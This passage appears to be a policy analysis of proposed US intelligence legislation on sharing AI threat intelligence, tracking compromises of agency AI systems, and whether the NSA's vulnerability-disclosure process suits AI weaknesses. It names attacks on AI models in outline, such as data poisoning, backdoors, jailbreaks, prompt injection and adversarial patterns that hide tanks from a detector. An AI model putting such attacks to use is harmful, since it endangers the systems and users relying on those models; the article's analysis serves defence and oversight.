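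The Senate Intelligence Committee's report describes the partners as frontier AI developers, meaning those that build the most advanced models. The bill is worded differently and covers anyone who develops, deploys or operates AI models, or critical infrastructure for them, and provides that service to an intelligence agency or the department. That could include the small company that trained the Army's vehicle detector, but it would exclude a leading developer that refused government work. The bill also requires a participant to be a "United States citizen", which is an odd requirement for a company and probably needs redrafting.

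Participants could share the intelligence only with intelligence agencies and other eligible companies, unless the NSA gave permission. A company that learned of a backdoor in a free, widely used model might therefore need the NSA's approval before warning a hospital that used the model.

In its report, the committee also directs the FBI and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, which coordinates American efforts against foreign spies, to brief AI companies and researchers and ask them for information. This direction is not limited to government suppliers. The committee says it has "repeatedly heard" that the government lacks contact with leading AI firms about espionage. Directions in committee reports are not law, but agencies usually take them seriously.

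Section 703 would add subsection (f) to an existing law on AI in the intelligence agencies. The agencies' chief AI officer would have to set up a process within 180 days to track and evaluate compromises of the confidentiality, integrity or availability of their AI systems. The NSA director, as National Manager for National Security Systems, would help. After a few years, the records could show whether attackers mostly steal models, poison data or plant instructions, which nobody can tell from public sources.

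The subsection does not require the agencies to publish their records or share them with companies. It also leaves open what counts as a compromise. A stolen model clearly counts. A patterned tarpaulin over a tank makes the detector give a wrong answer without changing its software, so an agency might record that as an ordinary error.

The tracking would cover the intelligence agencies, several of which belong to the department, but not an ordinary Army drone unit. The defence bill the House passed in July would set up a broader programme to identify, track, analyse and fix AI incidents and weaknesses across the whole department, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Vincent (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight of in-use* that in October a bipartisan group of senators proposed reporting requirements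 and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors.

### The NSA's conflict of interest

The NSA's job of protecting American systems can conflict with its spying. Suppose it learned that a pattern hid vehicles from a freely available detector that both American and Chinese engineers had adapted. If it warned the American users, they could retrain their detectors, but the warning might reach China. If it kept quiet, American forces could use the pattern to hide their tanks, but American detectors would remain vulnerable to anyone else who discovered the pattern.

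The NSA has both kept ordinary software flaws secret and disclosed them. For years it used a hacking tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows, and it reportedly told Microsoft about the flaw only after losing control of the tool. North Korean hackers then used the tool in the WannaCry attack of May 2017, which disrupted British hospitals. In January 2020, the NSA publicly warned of another serious Windows flaw that it had reported to Microsoft.

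The government's main safeguard is the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose current rules date from November 2017. Agencies submit flaws that are new and not publicly known to a board, which weighs their value for spying against the danger to people who use the affected product. The board includes the homeland security and commerce departments as well as the CIA and the defence department, and the NSA runs its secretariat. In its first public figures, the government reported disclosing 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, but not how many it kept secret, so outsiders can't judge how the board balances the two.

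The process fits AI poorly. Its rules exclude the misuse of a product's normal features and the discovery that a product has no built-in security by design. An agency could argue that prompt injection falls under one of these exclusions, because the model is only processing text as it normally does. In one afternoon, a program might also find thousands of patterns that fool a detector, too many for a board of senior officials to discuss individually.

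Disclosure may also do less good for AI than for ordinary software. Microsoft can fix a flaw in Windows for everyone, but an AI developer may have no reliable repair for a backdoor or a jailbreak. Supporters of secrecy could use this to argue for keeping more AI weaknesses secret. But the case for disclosure is stronger than the lack of a patch suggests, because users who know about a weakness can still limit what the model may do or have people check its answers, and the same weakness may affect several companies' models.

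Section 710 would give the NSA director 90 days to evaluate whether the process works for AI weaknesses, including evasion, poisoning, extraction and attacks on a model's safety limits. The director would have to report to the intelligence committees on whether the process would send companies too many notices. If the director found that the process was inadequate and that the public interest in reviewing these weaknesses was strong enough, the NSA would have another 30 days to set up a way to handle them.

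The director would also have to brief the committees on whether AI's growing ability to find ordinary software flaws strengthens the case for disclosure. It probably does, because a secret flaw is less useful when others are likely to find it soon. The encryption weaknesses that AI developers disclosed in December 2026, according to CBS News, are an example.

Section 710 leaves the evaluation to the agency with the conflict of interest. The director would have to consult the heads of the FBI and the CIA, which also spies abroad. The bill does not name CISA or NIST, whose main concern would be protecting the users, though the director could choose to consult them.

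Under Section 701, companies could use the intelligence they received only against malicious foreign activity that exploits American AI. The NSA would have to consult a civil liberties official and could not favour one company over another or use the pilot to set rules for developing AI. It would also have to report on the results before the three years ended. Information that companies gave the government would be exempt from public records requests and keep its trade secret protection.

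These protections do little about the conflict. The limit on use covers the intelligence that the NSA gives to companies, but not what companies tell the NSA. If a developer reported a weakness that it couldn't yet repair, nothing in section 701 would expressly stop the agency's hackers from using it against a foreign system built on the same model. Congress could add a limit on the NSA's use in one sentence. Until it does, a cautious developer might report the weakness first to Carnegie Mellon's coordination centre, because the centre normally publishes what it receives.
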